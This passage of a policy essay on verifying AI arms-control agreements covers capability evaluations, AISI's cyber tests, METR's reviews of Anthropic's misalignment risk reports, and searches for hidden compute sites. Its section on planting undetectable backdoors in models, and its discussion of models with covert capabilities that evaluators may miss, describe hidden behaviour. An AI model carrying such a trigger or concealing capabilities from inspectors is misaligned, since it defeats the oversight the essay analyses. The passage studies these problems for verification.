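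The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. A program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will clearly never print "attack". Engineers have proved much harder things, including that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires.

Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem does not cover a model with a fixed limit on the length of its input and output. Such a model has finitely many possible inputs, so an inspector could in principle try them all. In practice there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an input of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. The theorem applies more directly when the model can write and run its own programs with unlimited memory.

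Proving that a model cannot break into a defended network would require a mathematical definition of that ability, and nobody has written one. The definition would have to cover networks and software that do not exist yet. Engineers could more easily prove something about the equipment around the model, for example that it lets only chess moves out. That proof would show that the model cannot attack anybody through that equipment, but the state could copy the weights and run them elsewhere.

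### Behaviour that testing cannot find

A result from cryptography is more troubling for inspectors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loan applications. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, a hidden way to change the model's answer, and anyone who holds its secret key can get an application approved by altering it very slightly.

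"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that someone could plant a backdoor in any classifier so that a tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs could not feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Finding a revealing input would be as hard as forging a signature, so the result depends on the standard assumption that nobody can do that with a practical amount of computing.

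Letting the tester read the weights removes that guarantee, because the tester might recognise the added machinery. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for two simple kinds of model, a backdoor can stay hidden from an efficient tester who has the weights and the training data. Their proof assumes that other mathematical problems are hard, as cryptographers believe.

An inspector therefore cannot rule out a planted behaviour with any practical number of question-and-answer tests. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can also survive further training, so the single worked example that unlocked Taylor's models might not work here. But they prove only that such backdoors can exist, and don't estimate how common they are. The result that holds even when the tester has the weights has not been extended to large language models. Changing a classifier's answer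 is also much simpler than hiding the many skills an intrusion requires, though a state might hide a switch that releases those skills.

Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest verifying the training, which does not depend on finding the backdoor. In the two simple kinds of model, the dishonest trainer followed the prescribed method and tampered only with the random numbers it started from. The trainer cannot do this if the verifier supplies those numbers or both sides generate them together. Harack and colleagues' proposal to draw a model's initial weights from a checkable random source would therefore also help. A full cryptographic proof that a model was trained correctly takes considerably more work than the training, and the method suits a standard procedure better than one that the developer keeps changing.

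*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) narrows the threat a little. It considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If such training can teach the model a rule for recognising the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor of this kind that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an inspector who does not know whether a trigger exists will not have any. The result also does not cover secrets that someone writes directly into the weights.

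### The hardest network, before and after Astra

A negative result can go out of date quickly, as became clear on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks by three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, AISI's most difficult simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed.

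Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the network with a security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
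| Median time to break in | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right choice when testing what a model can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not show that the public version could break into a real company.

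Zero Energy also shows why a failure can be hard to interpret. AISI had planted a weak path in its earlier networks, so testers knew that a model that failed had missed something. It planted none in Zero Energy, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could have meant either that Sol was not good enough or that the network was secure. Astra then got in, which showed that the network was vulnerable and that Sol had not been good enough.

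A test with many separate tasks gives more warning than a single pass or fail. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on one that uses real systems of varying difficulty. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges (15 per cent) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 per cent). Sol therefore had plenty of hacking ability, even though it scored zero on Zero Energy. An inspector who saw Sol's 15 per cent would know that the ability was developing, but could hardly have guessed that a later model would more than double that score.

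The 5,800 attempts in our opening example would cost about a million dollars at $168 a run, assuming failures cost as much as successes. That is a small sum for a government, so sampling error is probably the easiest of the inspectors' problems to solve with money.

Developers sometimes decline to claim that their models lack a capability. In OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that level based on its preliminary tests. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating for both Astra models. A treaty could use the same standard and ban a model until its owner has ruled the capability out. This would put the burden of proof on the party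 that knows the model best, but it would also ban some harmless models whose owners could not rule the capability out.

### Evaluators inside a company

Cooperation from a model's owner helps, but METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that negative claims are still not easy to establish. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing, among other things, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

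METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, which is another negative claim. But in its review METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", and the first limitation it lists is that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

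Misalignment is harder to rule out than a skill, because it depends on what a model would choose to do in situations that testers may not have thought of. But METR has also found problems with claims about ability. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined an earlier argument, from February 2026, that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR saw some confidential material and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

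METR had much wider access for the August report, including a private version and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different reports and models, so comparing them gives only a rough indication of the effect of access. Still, the second review reached a firmer conclusion about the risk and raised a specific doubt about the threshold, as one would hope with better evidence.

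Anthropic has since gone further. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese report, describes how six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. The company cannot veto their risk analyses. The American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory never had comparable access. A government might accept such evaluators in a company that sells chatbots, but it would be far more reluctant to let a rival's experts work inside a military laboratory. METR's experience suggests that experts with less access would have to leave more questions open.

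### Testing a rival's published models

A government can test some models without permission. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which anyone can download. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comparing them with American models on 19 tests. The largest gap was in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

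These conditions are close to ideal for a tester. The Americans could run the models on their own computers, make as many attempts as their resources allowed, and train the models further without the developer knowing what they had tried. An inspector could use the worked-example method from Taylor's contest on any of these models.

Testing a model's published weights gives only a lower limit on what its developer can do. If a DeepSeek model can break into a network, the company has that capability, but if it cannot, the company may still have a better model that it has not released. The evaluation also does not cover models that a Chinese intelligence service may have trained. A rival's test may not be thorough either, because a government that wants to show its own industry is ahead has little incentive to get the best performance out of a foreign model. Its test may therefore underestimate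 the model, which for arms control is more dangerous than overestimating it.

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough chips and skill can train it further, so inspectors should estimate how much capability a well-funded group could add. If they find that a few thousand dollars' worth of training brings the model close to the forbidden level, they should not report that it lacks the capability.

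### What inspectors could put in writing

For the model in our example, inspectors writing a careful finding might report that the file with a given fingerprint failed in all 6,000 attempts on 20 practice networks, each of which a stronger model or a human team had already shown to be breakable. They would add that they had the weights, trained the model on worked examples, and gave it tools and ten times the usual budget, by which point its scores had stopped rising. They would also list what they could not try, such as the owner's private software.

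The inspectors should also report how the model does on simpler tasks. If it cannot exploit a known flaw even when someone points it out, its failure to take over a whole network is much more believable. If it manages every step separately and fails only when it has to combine them, better software around the model might be enough for it to succeed. A treaty should therefore set its limit well below the level of capability considered dangerous. The margin would have to allow for later training and for imperfect elicitation, which made a difference of about 12 points on two of McFadyen's tests.

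The inspectors could say that, in the conditions they describe, the model is unlikely to succeed more than about once in 2,000 attempts on networks like those they used. This finding would not cover different networks, or a planted behaviour that only the model's owner can trigger. It should expire when the owner trains the model further or gives it important new tools, and in any case after a few months, because elicitation methods improve even if the weights do not change.

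Inspectors would also need to know that they had tested the declared model. If the state committed to fingerprints of its weights throughout a declared training run, inspectors could confirm that the tested model's fingerprint matches the last one. This would stop the state from substituting a weaker model.

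## Searching for undeclared computing sites

A state could pass every test on its declared models while training another at an undeclared site. Inspectors would have to search for that site without an address or a declaration to check.

In *How to Catch a GPU* (GPUs are the chips that most AI developers use), Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: stopping declared sites from breaking the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to declared sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the first task gets the most attention. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and has many more ordinary buildings around it.

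### Following the chips

The search can begin with chip manufacturing, which depends on a few suppliers. TSMC and ASML dominate their markets, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that advanced AI chips need. Inspectors with access to these suppliers could record each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would detect violations of almost any size, since inspectors would track every chip individually. Inspectors would then only have to search for chips made before the tracking began.

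Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimates that the world has 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million (78 per cent) have an identified owner. These are probably not counts of individual chips, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures capacity in H100-equivalents. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect that further research could identify most of these owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden site. This limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s could do about 30 of our 90-day runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time.

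Inspectors may also know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI has located sites holding only 15 per cent of the stock, though it looked only for large ones. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI assessed Meta's "Prometheus" data centre in Ohio using land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment. Prometheus uses 691 megawatts (MW), and Meta does not hide the site. A secret military site would probably leave no public permits.

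Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can escape the records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

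One of the largest alleged smuggling cases involves a comparison like the IAEA's material balance. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own checks of its sites found about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 missing chips do not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's calculation allows that none of them reached China. Customs records can show a similar gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports.

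Most smuggled chips probably serve ordinary companies, and a Chinese government that joined an agreement could declare them. But a state planning to cheat could set chips aside before the agreement began. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, estimates that if China started a year early, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence (quoted in a comment under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*). That would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents of today's stock. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

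### What satellite pictures can show

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so analysts look for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and typically has large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers beside a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual, as only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling.

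Koopmanschap and Barten rated each search method for sites that nobody is trying to conceal. The sizes are in H100-equivalents.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What the searcher needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | No cooperation from the state |
| Pictures from aircraft | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails | Access to the airspace |
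| Electricity data | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails | Help from the power companies |
| Documents and human sources | Works | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Varies |

The evidence for the 10 MW limit on satellite detection is thin. It comes from tests of a single program, written by Joshua Clymer, that identifies data centres in satellite pictures. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Intelligence agencies have better pictures and may be able to find smaller sites. But recognising every large data centre in a test does not show how many factories and warehouses a program would wrongly flag when searching a whole country.

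Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They add that this range is very uncertain.

Even a reliable 10 MW limit would become less useful each year. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, so the 32,000 chips in our 90-day run would draw about 42 MW, well above the limit. If the compute needed for the same model falls by a factor of three each year, the run will need 14 MW after one year and less than 5 MW after two. Newer chips would lower these figures further, since Scher and Thiergart report that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Even without either improvement, a state with 10,000 H100s at one site, right at the satellite limit, could complete 10²⁶ operations in less than ten months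 at the same speed per chip.

### Reading the electricity meters

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) looks for much smaller sites. Developers can divide a training run among many sites, each training its own copy of the model and occasionally exchanging updates with the others. The smallest site Parshall considers has 16 H100s, because a draft treaty from MIRI would let clusters below about that size go unregistered.

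Sixteen H100s and the rest of their servers use about 16 kilowatts (kW), and cooling raises the total to about 26 kW. An average American household uses 1.2 kW, so a site this size would stand out in a house. That leaves commercial and industrial customers to search. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average.

Inspectors can also look at when a building uses electricity. Most businesses use much less at night, so their average load is about half their peak. Chips in a training run work around the clock, which keeps the average close to the peak. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had an average above 90 per cent of the peak in a typical month. If that share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 to check. However, the sample came mostly from campuses and included very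 few industrial meters, and factories are more likely to run all night.

This explains why Parshall is more optimistic about small sites than Koopmanschap and Barten, who consider a steady load of 100 kW indistinguishable from refrigeration or telephone equipment. They look mainly at how much power a building uses, while Parshall also looks at how that use varies over the day and would send inspectors to the buildings that still look suspicious. Parshall takes the 10 MW limit for satellites from Koopmanschap and Barten, so the two papers are not independent on that point.

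Power companies have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kW. The provincial power company eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent, largely with smart meters. Part of its system compared the electricity entering a line with the amount customers paid for, a method that detects theft but would miss a computing site that paid its bills.

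China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining in 2021 is a closer comparison, because the miners also ran computers day and night. In June, Sichuan province ordered the closure of 26 projects that the grid company had identified. In September, the central government ordered officials to analyse abnormal electricity use across the country. Yet University of Cambridge figures for that month put China at 22.3 per cent of the world's Bitcoin computing, up from almost none in August. The national search had barely begun, so these figures are not a full test of it, but the government had evidently missed a large industry for months despite having access to its own grid data.

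Automatic alarms would not remove the need for human judgement. Parshall added recordings of real training jobs to real electricity data and often detected them, especially near the building. But the detectors were set to allow about one false alarm a day on each line. Across the roughly 200,000 local power lines in the United States, that would produce six million false alarms a month. (These tests are in the paper's appendices, which Parshall says an AI wrote.)

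Parshall also assumes the data are genuine and leaves out electricity generated off the grid, which is a more basic problem for an arms agreement. An American regulator can demand records from an American power company, but to search China the same way, the United States would need the Chinese government to hand over its grid records and would have to trust that nobody had altered them. Parshall's method is therefore much better suited to a government looking for a private company's secret site than to one looking for a rival state's.

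### How many sites to visit

Suppose these clues leave N buildings that might contain a hidden site, and k of them do. Inspectors visit n buildings at random without going to any of them twice. If they always recognise a hidden site when they visit one, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of groups of n buildings that inspectors could choose from all N. C(N − k, n) is the number of those groups that contain no hidden site, so the fraction C(N − k, n)/C(N, n) is the chance that inspectors miss all k hidden sites.

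| Hidden sites among 1,000 buildings | Visits needed for 95% confidence of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 5 | about 450 |
| 50 | about 57 |

Splitting a project among more buildings makes each one less conspicuous, but inspectors need to find only one to start asking questions. If they fail to recognise a hidden site half the time, they need about twice as many visits in the last two cases.

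Parshall uses a close approximation of this formula to estimate how many visits the United States would need. The hardest sites to find are inside larger businesses, where computing is only a small share of the electricity use. Parshall assumes that the meters would reveal any site using more than a fifth of its host's electricity. About 235,000 American businesses are large enough to host 16 chips under that rule, but fewer than a thousand could host 2,048.

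The next table shows the visits needed each year for a 95 per cent chance of finding part of a secret training run within two years. The number of sites in the run is in brackets.

| Size of the run | 16 chips per site | 128 chips per site | 2,048 chips per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 24,112 (13 sites) | 8,239 (2 sites) | 329 (1 site) |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2,649 (131 sites) | 1,627 (18 sites) | 329 (1 site) |
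| 10²⁷ operations | 267 (1,313 sites) | 181 (174 sites) | 77 (12 sites) |

Larger runs are easier to find because they need more sites. A run of 10²⁷ operations at one site would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW to finish within two years. That is as much electricity as 26,000 homes use, and satellites could easily detect such a site. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States could hide that load under the one-fifth rule, most of them well documented, such as refineries and steel mills. A run of 10²⁶ operations could finish in two years at a single site with 2,048 chips and a load of 3.3 MW, which Clymer's program would probably have missed.

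These figures assume that each chip sustains about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, twice the speed in our earlier examples, by using less precise arithmetic. The two-year period also assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress. Parshall calculates that, at today's pace, a run longer than about four and a half months would not be worth starting, because a later one with better chips and methods would overtake it. A state would need more than 100,000 H100s to perform 10²⁷ operations in that time. That many chips would be easier to detect, but inspectors would have less time to find them.

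The table also assumes that inspectors know how large the sites are. If they don't, they need about 800 visits a year for a run of 10²⁷ operations, 6,700 for 10²⁶ and 40,000 for 10²⁵. The American workplace safety regulator, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so Parshall considers the two larger runs manageable. But a run divided among many sites would take about four times as many visits if inspectors recognised a site only half the time and the first check of the meters were as crude as the simplest one Parshall tested.

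Foreign inspectors would take much longer. At New START's rate of 18 inspections a year, the 57 visits in the easy case would take just over three years, and the 450 in the harder case would take 25. The United States and China could instead each search their own territory and report to the other, but each would have to trust the other's search. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how either government would check that the other was enforcing the rules.

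### People who know about the site

Tips can shorten the search considerably. If a source narrows the 1,000 buildings to 100 that still include all five hidden sites, inspectors need 45 visits instead of 450. Scher and Thiergart consider using spies, whistleblowers and interviews highly feasible, and think governments could have these methods ready in less than a year.

A tip may also come from somebody who has never seen the chips. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many other specialised components, so their suppliers' records could reveal an undeclared site. Once inspectors have a building to visit, its plans could help them look for hidden rooms.

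Human sources also become less useful as sites shrink, because fewer people work at each one. But a project with many small sites still needs people to install and repair the equipment. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip site needs about one repair visit a year, so the 131 sites in the table would need one or two full-time technicians. Electricians, internet providers and the staff of each host business might also notice something. A single site with 2,048 chips could involve fewer people.

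### What a search for chips would miss

A state that steals a finished model can skip the large training run that these methods are designed to find. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model with a trillion one-byte weights, so the state would need only one site of the smallest size that Parshall considered.

A small team working on better training methods might be just as hard to find. Its most important result could be a method, described in a few pages of notes, that cuts the compute needed to train a dangerous model by a factor of ten. Inspectors who did not know about the method would keep looking for sites ten times too large.

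## Whether enough data can reveal intent

A search that misses sixteen chips or a few pages of notes leaves a government unsure what its rival has built. The government might instead try to find out what the rival intends to do. An undeclared cluster would be much less alarming if Washington could establish that Beijing would never attack its networks. If Washington found that Beijing would attack, it could start preparing its defences before anybody found the cluster.

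Intent here includes what a government would do in circumstances that have not arisen, such as a crisis over Taiwan or the discovery that its models are a year ahead of everyone else's. It differs from motive, since two governments might both plan to break into a rival's power grid, one to win territory and the other to strike first because it expects to be attacked.

### A strong claim and a weak one

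The strongest version of the claim is that a government with enough data could infer a rival's plans, including those the leaders had discussed only among themselves. Few people assert this without qualification. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, comes closest. It separates technological secrets, such as an unpublished algorithm, from social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan. A clever enough person or AI could rediscover an algorithm without stealing it. Social secrets stay secret partly because people are hard to predict, and the paper suggests that "in an extreme limit" AI might closely approximate "what was said behind closed doors" without any spy or leak. It presents this as a possibility and lists AI's ability to forecast behaviour among the open questions.

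The weak form of the claim is that data can change how probable an intention seems. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) quotes Anshu Roy, the head of the American company Rhombus Power, on "the ability to predict what your adversaries are likely to do". Rhombus draws on more than 5,000 streams of public data in 250 languages. In late 2021 it analysed Russia's intentions using data as detailed as local business transactions, according to The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023). Four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the company put the probability of an invasion at 80 per cent. The forecast was good, but one success does not show how often the system gives 80 per cent to wars that never start.

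Military officials have made similar claims. In 2021 General Glen VanHerck, who commanded the defence of North American airspace, described an experiment in which AI detected changes at watched locations and prompted a closer look by satellite. "The ability to see days in advance creates decision space", he said in a briefing transcribed in *US Military Global Information Dominance Experiments*. Raven Sentry, an American system in Afghanistan, worked in much the same way. The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry* reports that the system predicted attacks with 70 per cent accuracy, about as well as human analysts but much faster, and that analysts used its warnings to decide where to point other sensors.

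Weinbaum and Shanahan (2018), in *Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age*, want agencies to combine data from many sources to understand what adversaries do and their "intended outcomes". They compare this with companies that use data to predict which car or toothbrush a customer will buy. Companies have millions of customers and soon learn whether they guessed right, whereas a government has few chances to check its predictions because it has only a handful of serious rivals and they rarely start wars. CSIS's *Addressing the National Security Implications of AI* similarly argues that crises are "by definition outliers" and so poorly suited to statistical analysis. Rivals may also hide their intentions, which customers rarely do.

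### Data about a state, and the state's own data

Most of these systems use data an observer holds about a state, such as satellite pictures, customs records, job advertisements and intercepted calls. These data can reveal a lot even when the state guards its secrets well. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, worries that enemies could find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations".

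The other kind of data is what the state collects, asks an AI model about, or uses for training. This data can reveal more about a plan, because somebody preparing an attack needs particular information. In 2015, the US government learned that hackers had stolen the personnel files of millions of its employees. Weinbaum and Shanahan point out that a rival could use those files to aim an influence campaign at individual officials, especially if it combined them with stolen financial and medical records. Questions put to a chatbot can be even more specific. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) reports that an Iran-linked user tried to use Claude to target American naval forces. Anthropic could disclose this because the user had used its model.

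A government with its own models and computers would leave no such record with a foreign company. Inspectors at a declared site might have a better chance of inferring intent, since the state would already have committed to fingerprints of its training data. But the neutral data centre would normally report only a yes or no, and a state would be less likely to accept a centre that also disclosed what the data was about.

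The state's own data can be ambiguous too. A government that wanted only to threaten retaliation might train a model on the control software of one foreign country's power grid, and so might a government planning an attack. The model would look hostile in either case, because a defender would have more reason to study its own grid.

### What ten clues are worth

The best argument for reading intent from data is that an attack takes preparation. A government that planned to shut down a rival's power grid would have to study the grid's equipment, build a copy to practise on, train or steal a suitable model, and rent servers abroad. It might also stockpile spare transformers in case of retaliation. Each step could leave a trace, and each trace has an innocent explanation. But if many traces appear together, it is less likely that all the innocent explanations are true.

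How much this argument proves depends on the likelihood ratio of each trace, which is how much more probable the trace is if the government is hostile than if it is not. The ratios multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

Suppose an analyst begins with a 5 per cent probability that a rival plans an attack, or odds of 1 to 19. A certain kind of purchase has a 60 per cent chance of turning up if the rival is planning an attack and a 40 per cent chance if it is not, so finding one multiplies the odds by 1.5. Ten independent clues of this strength multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. This raises them to about 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

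The clues may not be independent, however. If the rival decides to expand its cyber command, it will hire engineers, buy chips, lease a building and use more electricity. An analyst could find ten traces of this in ten databases and still have evidence of only one decision.

| What lies behind the ten clues | Combined ratio | Probability of a planned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent facts | 58 | 75% |
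| Three independent facts | 3.4 | 15% |
| One fact | 1.5 | 7% |
| Facts equally likely whether the rival plans attack or defence | 1 | 5% |

The last row shows the most serious problem for AI, because the same chips, staff and models can serve attack or defence. Even a million observations with a ratio of 1 would leave the analyst's estimate at 5 per cent.

The result also depends heavily on the analyst's starting probability, which these data do not supply. With the same ten independent clues, an analyst who starts at 1 per cent ends at 37 per cent, and one who starts at 20 per cent ends at 94 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly, so a government that hears from both still has to choose between their estimates.

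Some of the data in a very large collection will always look suspicious. If each of 5,000 data streams had a 1 per cent chance of looking unusual in a given week for harmless reasons, about 50 would look unusual each week. An analyst could pick the ten most alarming and tell a convincing story about them. A fair calculation would also include the streams that an attack plan should have disturbed but that stayed normal.

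One strong piece of evidence can be worth more than many weak ones. To raise the probability of a planned attack from 5 to 95 per cent, an analyst needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 361. That would take fifteen independent clues with a ratio of 1.5 each, which may be impossible to find. A genuine written order to attack on a certain date could provide enough evidence by itself.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

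Even an analyst who watched everything a rival did, instead of collecting clues, could not infer the rival's intent without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about AI systems that try to learn what a person wants by watching them, but governments that watch each other have a similar problem.

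In their model, an agent has a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The behaviour π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation, is therefore

π = p(R)

The observer knows the agent's behaviour, π, completely and has to infer its reward function, R. But the observer doesn't know how good the agent's planner, which turns R into π, is at getting what the agent wants. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner could ignore R and always produce π.

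A state that strengthens its own networks and never attacks anyone else's may want peace and choose sensible ways to keep it, or it may want war and always choose the action that serves that aim worst. The second explanation is absurd, but both predict exactly the same behaviour, so no further observation could distinguish between them.

When several explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a few symbols to the program, so the explanation that a state wants war but pursues it incompetently is almost as simple as the explanation that it wants peace and pursues it competently.

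Some of the simplest explanations of an agent's behaviour are useless. One is that the agent wants nothing and merely acts as it does. Another is that in each situation it wants to do exactly what it does there. Either explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A believable account of the agent's aims and mistakes also has to describe its biases in detail, so it is probably longer, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally and call it a conjecture.

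The theorem limits prediction less than it limits the discovery of goals. An observer who knew π would know whether the state would attack in a given crisis, and might not care why. Real governments never have that knowledge, because they see a rival only in the situations that have occurred. A government waiting for a decisive lead in AI could behave just like one that would never attack, until it gained the lead. To predict what a rival will do next, an analyst has to assume something about its goals or how it pursues them.

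Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they include a judgement about what counts as reasonable behaviour. A common one is that agents are roughly rational but make random errors, so that

probability of an action ∝ e^(value of the action)

If a government picks option A over option B nine times in ten, this formula puts the value of A above that of B by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. The formula rules out a government that wants war but mostly chooses peace by mistake, because it assumes that a government that wants war will choose it more often than peace.

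Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption too strong, because people also make systematic errors. A government that habitually exaggerates threats might buy far more attack tools than it needed, and an analyst using the formula could mistake its fear for ambition. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that weaker assumptions, combined with enough data, will suffice. People can judge one another's aims, often with similar results, so they must already share some such assumptions.

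But people don't share all of them. The paper cites a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. American and Chinese analysts could likewise agree on every fact about a data centre and still disagree about what its owner wanted.

### Signals that a hostile government would avoid

In a related dispute among international relations scholars, Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that states cannot reliably judge each other's intentions from domestic character or behaviour, so great powers will normally compete. Four scholars responded in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015), including Mark Haas and John Owen, who are known for research on how ideology affects which states regard each other as threats.

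Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd have put more weight on costly signals in their other work. Promises of peace tell a rival little because a government planning an attack would make them too. An action is more informative if it would cost a hostile government much more than a peaceful one. Let b be what a government gains if its rival trusts it. An action separates the two types completely if

cost to a peaceful government < b < cost to a hostile government

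Suppose trust is worth 5 to a government, which can earn it by allowing large AI training runs only at jointly monitored sites. A peaceful government would accept, since it loses only 2 through delays and exposed secrets. A hostile one would refuse because it also has to give up the attack it was planning, which brings its loss to 8.

Real signals are less clear. If 60 per cent of peaceful governments and 10 per cent of hostile ones would accept such monitoring, a peaceful government is six times as likely to accept it as a hostile one. A rival that saw a 50 per cent chance of hostile intent would lower its estimate to 14 per cent after the government accepted.

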